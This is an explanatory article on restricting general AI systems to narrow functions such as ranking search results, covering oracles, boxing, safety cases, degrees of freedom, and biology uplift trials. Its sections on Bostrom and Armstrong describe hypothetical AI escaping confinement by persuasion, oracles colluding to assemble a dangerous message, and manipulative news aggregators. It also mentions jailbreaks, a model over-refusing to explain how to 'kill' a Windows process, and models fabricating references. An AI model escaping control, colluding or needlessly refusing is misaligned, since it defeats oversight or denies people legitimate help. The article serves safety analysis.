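# Restricting the capabilities of general AI systems as a safety strategy

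## What does it mean to restrict an AI system to certain functions?

A general AI system can handle tasks across many domains. Today's large language models, for example, can both translate contracts and debug programs. Restricting such a system means permitting it to do only some of what it is able to do. A developer might let it sort documents by relevance but not write any, or state a probability but not argue for it. This is meant to reduce the ways the system can do harm by limiting how it can affect the world. Function restriction limits what the system may output or do without changing its underlying abilities. Capability removal has the same aim, but tries to make the model itself unable to do something, either through its training data or by changing its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour.

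The idea of restricting a general AI system to certain functions was first discussed when such systems were hypothetical. According to the LessWrong wiki entry *Oracle AI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the name "oracle" for a superintelligent system that only answers questions, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected that even an oracle would have goals of its own. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) reviews the available methods of control and concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. In the 2014 interview *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, Bostrom described the AI then in use as mostly specialised systems that played chess or ranked search results but lacked general intelligence. Since the arrival of large language models, the system that ranks search results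 can be a general one whose other functions the developer has withheld, so the question raised about oracles now applies to existing products.

### From a label to an action

One way to order the functions that a developer might permit is to count how many different outputs each allows.

Classification allows the fewest possible outputs, because the system can only put its input into one of a few fixed categories. For example, researchers use a language model as a "judge" to label another model's text safe or unsafe, which *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) describes as standard practice in safety evaluation. A choice between two labels carries at most one bit of information, while a probability can carry more. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* (Armstrong, 2013) considers an oracle that may answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", and then one that may state a probability to three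 significant figures. The three-way answer carries at most about 1.6 bits, and a figure chosen from a thousand possible ones carries at most about 10. Armstrong worried that the extra capacity could carry a hidden message, though a more informative answer also saves follow-up questions.

The next function is ranking documents, as in Google's traditional list of links. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) puts Google's traffic at 16 billion queries a day. An ordered list of ten documents chosen from a million can carry about 200 bits of information, but the system writes none of the words in them. A system that may quote passages has a little more freedom because it also chooses where each quotation starts and ends. Google does this when it shows a paragraph from a web page above the links.

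Generating text is a more open function, since a page of free text can carry thousands of bits. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) uses the term "generative search engine" for an AI system that retrieves sources in response to a query and generates a summary of them, as Google's AI Overviews does. The most open function is acting through tools, where the model's output sets other software in motion. A coding agent, for example, edits files and runs the result. For systems like this, the number of bits in the output is not much of a guide to danger, since a three-word command can delete a database.

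### How a retrieval system works

Search engines have made ranking the most widely used function that produces no new text. A retrieval system selects and ranks items from a stored collection, which the operator indexes before anyone searches it. In an older, word-based system, the index records which documents contain each word and how often. In a newer "dense" system, a neural network called an encoder turns each document into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.

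When a user types a query, the system converts it into the same form as the documents and scores them against it. BM25, which *MSRS* (2025) uses to represent word-based methods, scores a document by how often the query's words occur in it. A dense system instead compares vectors by dot product or cosine similarity (*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, 2026). The dot product is found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. For example, if vectors had only two entries and the query were (0.6, 0.8), a document at (0.8, 0.6) would score 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, one at (1, 0) would score 0.6, and one at (−0.8, 0.6) would score 0. Cosine similarity also divides by the lengths of the two vectors, which are all 1 here, so it gives the same scores. The top document may share no words with the query. Checking every vector in a large index would take too long,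 so dense systems use approximate nearest-neighbour search (*Large Reasoning Embedding Models*, 2025), which finds most of the closest vectors without checking all of them.

The system then returns the documents with the highest scores. Some systems then reorder this short list. In the *MSRS* experiments, Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, gave each of the top 20 documents a relevance score, and the researchers reordered the list by those scores.

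A retrieval system can return only items in its index, whatever scoring method it uses. A user who asks for instructions that nobody has written gets the closest match in the index. A generative search engine also generates answers, and without that function it would be a retrieval system. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (2026) divides such an engine into content retrieval, which fetches the top-ranked web sources, and answer generation, in which a language model summarises those sources and writes a reply that cites them.

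### Language models inside retrievers

Calling a retrieval system "non-generative" describes its output but says little about what is inside it. *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* (2025) traces how retrievers moved from matching terms to using early neural networks, then pre-trained language models such as BERT, and then the large language models behind today's chatbots. BERT reads text but was never meant to write it at length. Meta's Llama, after further training on MS MARCO, a standard collection of search queries, significantly outperformed the BERT-based retrievers. According to *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, single-vector retrievers built on large language models dominated the leaderboards and were widely used by April 2026.

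Engineers can turn a language model into a document retriever by adapting the vectors it already computes. To predict the next word, the model computes an internal vector for each piece of the text it has read. Engineers pool those vectors into one and train the model until the vector for a query lies close to the vectors for the documents that answer it. Retrieval doesn't require the next-word prediction. *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* (2026) describes two retrievers built on the same open model, Mistral 7B. NV-Embed-v2's developers trained it only to produce vectors, while GritLM's developers trained it to write text as well. GritLM uses the same weights for both functions, and the software around it determines which one a user gets. Running GritLM only as a search engine therefore restricts a system that could otherwise answer in prose.

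A model that only ranks search results still draws on its other abilities. *A Comparative Study of Specialized LLMs as Dense Retrievers* found that models specialised in programming were better than most others at retrieving ordinary text, without any training on that task. *Large Reasoning Embedding Models* reports that conventional retrievers still do badly on queries that require reasoning, and developers have begun to design retrievers for such queries. Demand for better search therefore leads developers to use more capable models, even though the output is still a plain list of links.

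### Interface, weights and surroundings

Restricting an AI system to certain functions means running the full model but using ordinary software to pass on only the permitted kind of output. For example, a program that uses Gemini to score documents for relevance can accept a number and discard anything else, even though Gemini could write an essay about each document.

A looser version of the same limit consists only of instructions. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) includes a prompt that tells a model to answer "using only the provided summarized web search results" and to follow every sentence with a citation. No software in this setup stops the model from using what it learned in training, so the limit holds only as far as the model complies. This makes it less reliable than the limit on a program that can accept only a number.

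Capability removal targets the model's weights. Developers filter dangerous material out of the training data, or alter the trained model to erase what it learned from such material. If this succeeds, the model lacks the capability no matter how people access it, even if someone steals a copy and builds their own interface to it.

Isolation restricts a system's surroundings. Armstrong's version puts the machine in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, gives it no manipulators and little or no control over moving parts, and buries the whole arrangement in a concrete bunker. A more ordinary example is a computer with no internet connection. Isolation by itself does not limit what the system may write to its user, so a language model on an offline laptop can still write anything it is capable of writing. A search engine, by contrast, is connected to the whole web but permitted only to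 rank results. The limits also differ in what it takes to undo them. Plugging in a cable is enough to end network isolation, and a programmer can lift a function restriction by editing the software, but restoring a capability that has truly been removed from the model's weights takes new training or outside information.

### Limiting what a system can do and shaping what it wants

The field's standard division between capability control and motivation selection comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Capability control methods try to avoid bad outcomes by limiting what an AI can do, according to *Superintelligence 13* (2014), Katja Grace's chapter summary for a reading group. Motivation selection methods instead try to influence what the AI wants to do, according to the EA Forum's *Motivation selection method*.

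Function restriction, capability removal and isolation are all forms of capability control, a category that Bostrom divided differently. His "boxing" covers both physical isolation and limits on the flow of information. John Danaher's commentary on Bostrom's chapter, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes the extreme case, a system that receives questions by teletype and can reply only "yes" or "no", which amounts to function restriction. "Stunting" means hampering the AI itself, with slow hardware or data from one narrow field, so it is closer to capability removal. Bostrom's other two methods are incentives, which arrange the environment so that cooperating is in the AI's interest, and tripwires, which shut the project down when a test detects something alarming.

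Bostrom regarded all of these as supplements. Grace's later summary, *Superintelligence 20*, describes capability control as a short-term measure and says that developers will at some point want to select the AI's motivations, because restrictions have to hold against an adversary that may be better at finding gaps than their builders are at closing them. In a 2015 talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, Bostrom argued that human hackers constantly find bugs in secure software, so nobody should be confident that a superintelligence could not. Disconnecting the network cable helps, but human hackers also get across such gaps by talking employees into handing over their account details. "Sooner or later, it will out," Bostrom concluded, and only a system that shares human values would still be safe afterwards.

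Stunting has a different problem, which Danaher describes as a dilemma. Developers who limit the system too much end up with just another dumb piece of software, but a system they limit too little can overcome the handicap. Even a system given only facts about peptide chemistry might infer much more from them than its developers expected.

This argument is about confining a superintelligence forever. It does not settle how well limits work on weaker systems, or how useful the extra time they provide would be. Grace made a similar point in notes on the chapter, comparing capability control to slowing down research, which is useful while people search for something better. But Grace added that a controlled AI might be almost as useful as an uncontrolled one with the right goals, or might help people reach a more stable situation. Armstrong thought that engineers probably already had a good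 idea of how to do capability control, so further research would achieve more if it focused on motivation. Armstrong still favoured confining the AI, because closing off every means of escape except persuasion would be "a definite achievement".

### How safety cases word these limits

In current practice, such limits appear in safety cases, which are documented, structured arguments, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The practice comes from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 112 studies and sorted the claims that developers can make about AI. In one type, which they call "capability-limited", the developer claims that the system is safe because there is something it cannot or will not do. The table paraphrases their sample claims about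 an imaginary System X and adds where each limit would sit.

| What the claim limits | What it asserts about System X | Where the limit sits |
|---|---|---|
| Actuation | It cannot send direct commands to industrial equipment | Interface |
| Access | It cannot connect to external databases or the internet | Surroundings |
| Tool use | It can run only approved tools, in an isolated environment | Interface and surroundings |
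| Modality | It handles text only, with no images, audio or video | Interface, or weights if the model never learned the rest |
| Knowledge | It cannot retrieve or deduce anything outside an approved knowledge base | Index for retrieval, weights for deduction |
| Goals | It cannot start tasks or change parameters without human instruction | Model's trained behaviour, or the software that calls it |

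Lee and colleagues classify limits on actuation, access, tools and modality as control-based, because design choices outside the model enforce them. They classify limits on knowledge and goals as intrinsic, because these depend on the model's own properties. The classification depends on the mechanism, so a refusal is intrinsic if the model learned it in training, but control-based if it comes from a filter around the model.

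That groups refusal with inability, which is awkward. A model that declines to describe a pathogen may still hold the description in its weights, and in Bostrom's terms, teaching it to decline is closer to changing its motivation than its abilities. The knowledge claim has a similar problem. An engineer can inspect an index and confirm that the system cannot *retrieve* anything outside it, but it is far harder to establish that the model cannot *deduce* anything further.

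The two classes also need different arguments. For an intrinsic limit, the developer argues that the system could not cause serious harm however anyone modified or used it. For a control-based limit, in the sample argument of Lee and colleagues, the developer concedes that the system is capable of serious harm, then has to show that the controls keep it from using those capabilities, that nobody will modify it so that it can use them, and that nobody will steal the weights. A developer who relies on function restriction has to show all three.

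## Why might a system that only retrieves be safer than one that writes?

The operator of a retrieval system can read everything in its index before any user asks a question, and remove whatever looks dangerous. A generative system writes its reply after the question arrives, so nobody can inspect the reply in advance. Most of the case for restricting a general AI system to retrieval depends on this difference.

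### Degrees of freedom

In *Responsible AI for General-Purpose Systems*, Patro, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) try to quantify the difference using a system's "degree of freedom in output", which they define as the largest number of output values that can vary independently for a given input. A classifier with two categories has one degree of freedom, because if its output is either (1, 0) or (0, 1), anyone who knows one entry can work out the other. By the same reasoning, a classifier with n categories has n−1.

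Suppose a search engine returns the k most relevant documents out of n. Patro and colleagues write its output as a row of n entries, with a 1 for each document returned and a 0 for every other. The entries must add up to k, so anyone who knows n−1 of them can work out the last. By their count, a search over a million documents therefore has 999,999 degrees of freedom. A program that summarises a text by picking out whole sentences has one fewer degree of freedom than the text has sentences. A system that looks up answers in a fixed knowledge base has none, and neither does a customer-service chatbot that follows fixed rules.

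Patro and colleagues do not prove a figure for language models. They call the number "non-deterministically high" because a model can write replies with unrelated meanings to the same prompt. They then argue that the risks in each of eight areas, including privacy, safety and truthfulness, are absent, milder or easier to fix in traditional systems such as search engines.

The authors work at Phi Labs, part of the AI services company Quantiphi. They would rather steer generative systems with a combination of methods, such as filters on the output and retrieved documents for the model to write from, than have developers go back to search engines. They call a return to rigid, task-specific constraints a naive reduction that is "of course not desirable". A company that sells AI services has an interest in that conclusion, but it has no similar interest in exaggerating how safe search is, which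 counts slightly in favour of the comparisons.

### Inventing things

The comparisons are constructed examples, not experiments. In one, a user asks which dataset the researchers used in a study that does not exist. A search engine returns nothing, or irrelevant links, so the user can see that the search has failed. A language model replies that they used the "TrustBias-21" dataset, collected from Reddit posts, and makes up an author and a year.

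In another example, a user wrongly disputes that China was the largest producer of rice in 2020. A language model apologises and changes its answer to India, but a system that reads its answer from a knowledge base repeats "China" because the stored fact does not depend on what the user wants to hear.

*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports that ten models fabricated between 11.4% (OpenAI's GPT-5-mini) and 56.8% (Anthropic's Haiku 4.5) of their references. Many invented references get past human readers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers against bibliographic databases. Some references fail to match because of ordinary mistakes, so the researchers counted only the excess over the rate before language models came into wide use. They estimate that the four collections they studied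 gained 146,932 non-existent references in 2025. When they followed biology preprints into journals, 85.3% of the invented references were still in the published version.

The best models are now much better at declining questions they can't answer correctly. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 test of factual recall, defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including refusals. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 had the lowest rate, 4%. But a model can get a low rate by declining to answer, and the next lowest, 8%, came from LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered the most questions correctly, 79%. Its net score of 67, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, implies that it answered about 12% wrongly. A search engine can also give a user false information, but only if somebody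 has already published it, because a search engine can't make up a document.

Connecting a model to a search engine only partly stops it from inventing references. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested ten systems with web search, from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. Between 3% and 13% of the web addresses the systems cited did not work and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. The rate was 10.7% for the two "deep research" agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, and 4.8% for the eight simpler systems.

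This fault is easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a short program that checks whether an address works, and the share of dead links in the models' final answers fell below 1%. Software around a generative system can therefore guarantee that its sources exist, as a search engine does. It is harder to guarantee that the sources support what the model has written.

Google's AI Overviews show how large that gap can be. For the New York Times, the start-up Oumi examined 4,326 Google searches in two rounds. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, the generated answers were correct 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% with its successor, Gemini 3. But Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews* reports that more than half of the correct answers linked to pages that did not fully support them, so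 users often could not have confirmed a correct answer by following its links. This problem was more common with Gemini 3.

Google replied that the study had "serious holes". The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) points out that Oumi checked the answers with its own AI system, which can also make mistakes. It also notes that Google may answer a query accurately and then, seconds later, answer the same query inaccurately. The most important gap for this question, raised by The Decoder, is that Oumi did not test whether people would have found better answers in the ordinary list of links. The study shows that generated answers add errors and are hard to check, but not that users would be better informed without them.

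### Deleting a page and making a model forget

Patro and colleagues make a similar comparison for private data. A user asks whether a certain clinic is good for respiratory infections. A search over a controlled knowledge base returns pointers to its sources, or nothing if the knowledge base has no relevant record. A language model might repeat a remark it memorised in training, in which a named patient mentions their bronchitis. A search engine would also show the remark if it were in the index, but the operator could then remove it.

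The same goes for dangerous instructions. The operator of a search engine can remove pages that explain how to make nerve gas from easily available chemicals, so that searches no longer find them. The developer of a language model can train it to refuse such requests, but users get around this training with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to defeat it. The training can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Patro and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses to explain how to "kill" (stop) a Windows process because the question sounds violent. Removing pages about nerve gas from a search index doesn't affect searches about Windows.

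All this depends on the operator finding the right pages. Once the operator has identified a page, deleting it is simple. In a word-based index, the software removes the page's identifier from the entry for each word the page contains. In a dense index, it removes one vector. The other vectors don't change, because the encoder computed each document's vector separately. The operator can then look up the identifier to confirm that it is gone. Researchers have separately tested how often retrievers return harmful documents to people who ask for them.

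A language model has no such entry to delete. Each training example slightly changes many of the model's weights, and the model uses those weights for everything else it does. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) explains that there is no clean way to find and delete one piece of information in the weights. The sure way to remove a document's influence is to train a new model without it, which is often prohibitively expensive for a large model.

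Even then, the new model may be able to reconstruct what the document contained. In an example from Bogen and colleagues, a developer removes every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data, but the model can still produce something that looks like Spiderman because it generalises from other material. Methods that alter an existing model have the same problem. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) reports that an "unlearned" fact can often be reconstructed from related knowledge. A search engine does not reconstruct a deleted page from the remaining pages, although a user might infer its contents from them.

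Researchers have used an unusual kind of language model to measure the advantage of deleting facts from a store. In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) built small models that look up facts, such as Napoleon's date of birth, in a database of 54.6 million entries. The researchers did not score the models on predicting the looked-up values, so training did little to make the models memorise them. When the researchers deleted entries to make a model forget facts, it was statistically indistinguishable on a standard test of forgetting from a model that had never learned them, and its general abilities did not suffer. *Co-LMLM* (2026) reports the same for a later design, whereas a method that changed the weights made the model less useful.

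Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, checked 12,228 deletions of facts from such a model's database. With the database switched off, the model gave the deleted answer only 0.11% of the time, so its weights held almost none of the deleted facts. With the database switched on, it found the answer in 0.7% of cases using the original database and 13.6% using databases that the researchers had deliberately filled with paraphrases. For example, after they deleted the entry giving Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, the model used another entry that gave it as the seat of the country's government.

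The model was tiny by current standards, with 382 million weights, and the special databases held only a few hundred facts each, so the exact percentages may not carry over to larger systems. The problem of near-copies certainly carries over. An operator can easily delete a page from a web index and verify that it is gone, but any page that repeats it stays in the index unless the operator finds that one too, and the original is still on its own website for anyone who has the address.

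### Counting bits

The measure that Patro and colleagues propose to explain the practical advantages of retrieval does not work well, but those advantages do not depend on it. The measure grows with the index, so adding a million cake recipes to a search engine adds a million degrees of freedom without making the engine more dangerous. It ignores how many results the engine returns. It also gives a score of 1 to both a yes/no classifier and a system that outputs a single number, though the number can carry much more information.

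They also score systems inconsistently. A knowledge-base system gets 0 because the question and the stored facts together determine its answer, but a search engine gets n−1 even though the query, the index and the scoring rule determine its results in the same way.

The lack of a figure for language models is a bigger problem. A model writes its reply as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and each choice of token counts as a classification, a 500-token reply has 500 × 99,999, or about 50 million, degrees of freedom. That is a twentieth of the score of a search engine with a billion documents. If the whole reply counts as one choice among all possible replies, the score is a number with 2,500 digits. Because the score depends so heavily on whether a reply is counted as many choices or one, it cannot establish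 that writing is freer than searching.

Counting bits avoids this difficulty, because the total depends only on the number of possible outputs. A choice among N outputs carries at most log₂ N bits. There are about 2.8 × 10⁸³ ways to choose 10 documents from a billion, so the choice carries at most about 277 bits, or 299 if the order also matters. If a written reply uses a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries at most about 16.6 bits, and a 500-token reply carries at most about 8,300.

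| Output | Degrees of freedom | Most information it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" or "no" | 1 | 1 bit |
| One number from a thousand possible values | 1 | about 10 bits |
| One document from a billion | 999,999,999 | about 30 bits |
| Ten documents from a billion | 999,999,999 | about 277 bits |
| A 500-token reply | no figure proved | about 8,300 bits |

By this measure, a single search is much more limited than a single reply, but about 30 searches can carry as much information as the 500-token reply, and a person can run that many in an afternoon. Both totals are upper limits that no useful system would reach, because most sequences of tokens are gibberish and most sets of ten documents are irrelevant to the query. If only 1,000 documents are relevant, choosing ten of them carries at most about 78 bits.

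The count also gives every bit equal weight, regardless of how useful it is to the recipient. At 8 bits per character, 277 bits can hold a 34-character message, but a reader could extract that message from a list of links only by knowing the code. A system that writes can flatter, threaten or give instructions in plain English, which the reader can understand without a code.

The count's most important omission is the source of the words. Ten long web pages contain far more text than a 500-token reply, and the 277 bits measure only the system's choice of pages, not that text. But other people wrote the text before the user typed the query, so the system cannot add a sentence aimed at this user's particular fears or fill in a step that every published account omits.

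Because the documents already exist, people can also vet them. At one document a minute, a reviewer working eight hours a day would get through a company library of 100,000 documents in about 208 working days. A billion documents would take 10,000 reviewers just as long, so the operator of a web search engine has to rely mostly on automatic filters, which miss some harmful documents. Reviewers can't vet written replies in advance, because there are 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences of 500 tokens and nobody knows which one the model will produce until it does.

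However, vetting documents one at a time can miss documents that are harmless separately but dangerous together, for instance if one names a material and another explains how to process it. Even a reviewer who checks every document in a library cannot check every combination of them.

### A short list of permitted answers

The same weakness appears in a design for a far more dangerous system. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) deliberately assume the worst about an oracle: it may be arbitrarily intelligent, it values escape above everything else, and at least one message it could send would persuade or trick people into releasing it. They propose two designs: a counterfactual oracle, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, and a low-bandwidth oracle, which may choose only from a list of permitted answers.

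The designers must exclude from the list every message that could lead to escape. To allow more varied answers than "yes" and "no", they can estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and permit anything shorter. The oracle would still send a message that frees it if it could, but no such message is available.

Even a short answer can be useful. Suppose the list names 32 companies, so that each answer conveys 5 bits, and the designers ask whose shares will do best next week. At the end of the week they rank the companies by share performance and give the oracle a reward of (32 − r)/31, where r is the rank of the company it chose, so the reward ranges from 1 for the best company to 0 for the worst. Armstrong and O'Rourke also suggest a way to use the design where success is harder to judge. To find a promising research project, the designers could fund the oracle's choice and another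 project picked at random, then base the reward on how much better the oracle's project turns out.

The list alone does not make the oracle safe. The reward must also end with each question, so that the oracle chooses each answer only for the reward that answer will bring. If later events could also bring it reward, the oracle might give a series of answers that are each harmless but together bring about its release.

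Using several oracles can bring back the same danger. Suppose the designers are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. Each oracle can send only 32 possible messages, all safe, but together they can produce any of 32 × 32 = 1,024 longer messages, which nobody has shown to be safe.

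If the designers can check the first oracle's half of the answer by itself, they can reward that oracle and shut it down before they start the second, so neither has a reason to cooperate with the other. If they can judge only the complete answer, each oracle may supply half of a dangerous message, because both would benefit from escaping. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that break down into parts people can check one by one.

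A short list also doesn't stop an answer from changing the world. If the oracle names a company, investors may buy its shares and make the prediction come true. The design suits questions where announcing the answer does not change which answer is best.

A search engine that returns one document from a collection of 32 vetted ones satisfies the condition about the list. One that returns ten documents from a billion is far from satisfying it, because its output carries 277 bits, about 55 times the 5-bit allowance in the example, and a user can freely combine results from successive searches.

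Whether a search engine satisfies the condition about rewards depends on how its operator trains it. If engineers train a retriever on a fixed set of queries and matching documents and then leave its weights alone, what users do next doesn't affect its reward. If they keep adjusting the ranking to bring users back the following week, the reward no longer ends with each question. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the news aggregator as an existing example of a weak manipulative oracle. It holds users' attention with stories that reinforce their opinions, and it need not write any text itself.

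## What harm can a system still do if it only retrieves?

A system that only retrieves can still find dangerous material for someone who intends to use it, and how much this helps them depends mostly on what is in the index. The system can also influence people through the order of its results, which determines what they read first.

### Finding harmful documents

BehnamGhader, Meade and Reddy (2025), in *Exploiting Instruction-Following Retrievers for Malicious Information Retrieval*, tested whether retrievers return harmful text to people who ask for it. For each of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public dataset, they added a matching harmful passage to an index of Wikipedia text. They then ran the requests through six dense retrievers and counted how often each retriever returned the matching passage. For comparison, they also ran trivia questions that Wikipedia could answer.

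| Retriever | Harmful request: right passage first | Harmful request: right passage in top five | Trivia question: right passage first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 16.0% | 34.4% | 53.1% |
| Contriever | 50.2% | 71.9% | 53.1% |
| Promptriever | 49.2% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| BGE-en-icl | 52.7% | 78.5% | 74.7% |
| NV-Embed | 59.0% | 78.5% | 72.3% |
| LLM2Vec | 61.4% | 81.9% | 66.6% |

Four of the six retrievers ranked the right harmful passage first for more than half of the requests, and the best, LLM2Vec, did so for 61.35%. With any of the last four in the table, which are built on large language models, a user who looked at the top five results would have found the passage at least 78% of the time.

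LLM2Vec and Promptriever are retrievers built from language models that developers had trained to be safe, but they still returned harmful passages. A chatbot can write a refusal, whereas a retriever only scores documents, and some document always gets the highest score. Restricting a model to retrieval can therefore remove a safeguard it had as a chatbot, and the operator has to replace it with something outside the model, such as a query filter.

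The retrievers that did better on ordinary questions also tended to do better on harmful ones, so improvements in search help malicious users along with everyone else. More capable retrievers can also follow more detailed requests. When the index held ten harmful passages on the same subject, Promptriever usually ranked the one that matched the details of the request near the top.

These figures do not measure how much harmful material a person could find on the real web, because the researchers added the passages to the index themselves. A language model wrote the passages, and retrievers may rank model-written text above human-written text. A classifier confirmed that the passages were harmful, but not that their instructions would work.

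The contents of the index also affect any generative system that reads from it. When BehnamGhader and colleagues gave ten retrieved passages to Llama 3 8B, a Meta chat model trained to refuse harmful requests, a classifier flagged 67% of its answers as harmful.

### Does a system that writes help more than a search engine?

Restricting a general AI system to retrieval would do little to prevent misuse unless chatbots help malicious users more than search engines do. Anthropic argues that they could. The internet is full of contradictory and misleading information, and a website cannot help someone in real time when they get stuck in an unfamiliar procedure. A chatbot might point them to the reliable information and explain the practical details that written accounts leave out.

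Researchers have tested this mainly in biology, where the concern is that a language model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. They give one group the internet and another the internet plus a language model, then compare the results and call any improvement "uplift". This comparison is useful here because the internet-only group has roughly what a retrieval system would provide.

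By early 2025, people had reason to expect a large effect. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But nobody knew whether a novice could turn that knowledge into laboratory work.

The largest laboratory trial found no clear difference between novices who could use AI models and those who had only the internet. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The participants had eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to teach themselves five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked,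 including the AI summaries in search engines. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous questions.

Five people in the internet group (6.6%) and four in the AI group (5.2%) completed the three core tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it.

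The trial was this imprecise because so few people succeeded. The researchers had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would succeed. They calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other measures mostly favoured the AI group. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group reached the step. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube, whose search only retrieves videos made by other people,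 as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model.

A smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory had a result in the same direction. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no laboratory experience to do a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Three of the five who had OpenAI's 2024 model o1 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the model made no difference, chance alone would give the AI group a lead at least that large about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, so the trial does not show what either group could have done alone.

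### Why the laboratory effect was small

One explanation for Hong and colleagues' result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and cannot easily get from text. If so, better models might not help novices much more. Another explanation is that the models gave bad advice, in which case newer models might give better advice.

Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the transcripts and laboratory notebooks and found a good deal of bad advice. In one task, participants first had to choose the right materials, which required only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many of them had requested several options, including wrong ones, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 started the practical work with a combination and a method that could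 have succeeded, and 12 of those finished. The success rate at the practical stage could therefore have been as high as 41%, compared with 21% on the original count.

This weakens the case that practical skill was the main barrier. The models of 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so Rodriguez and colleagues think a new trial could find a larger effect. The reanalysis cannot show how much larger because it covers only the AI group. In the original trial, the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

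Trials without laboratory work have found much larger effects, even with models from the same period. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. Participants with AI had 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Their accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is closer to a 3.4-fold increase than to the "4.16× more accurate" reported in the paper.

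The sample was small. Ten people without a science background alternated between tasks with and without AI, and 47 with a technical background typically did one task each. Everyone knew which condition they were in. Still, the effect was large and appeared in seven of the eight sets of problems. On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices with AI scored 27.7%, novices with only the internet 5.1%, and experts with only the internet 22.2%.

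In the eighth set, the novices with AI scored slightly lower than those without it, 53.4% against 58.2%. The researchers had given every participant the published paper that described the method. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this removed most of the models' advantage because participants only had to read the method, not search for it. The evidence is weak, because the researchers also left out part of the instructions by mistake and some models refused to answer. But if Zhang and colleagues are right, the language models helped on the other tasks partly by finding the right information, which a good enough retrieval system could also do.

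None of these trials tested that possibility. Their control groups used ordinary web search, and no group used a retriever built on a modern language model. The trials therefore measure the gap between today's search engines and chatbots. The gap between a chatbot and the best retrieval-only system might be smaller.

### What a null result on older models shows

AI companies also run their own trials, usually with fewer people. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one such trial by Anthropic and none by six other developers, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some groups had only basic internet resources, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. According to Zhang and colleagues, the groups with Claude did notably better,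 which contributed to Anthropic's decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections.

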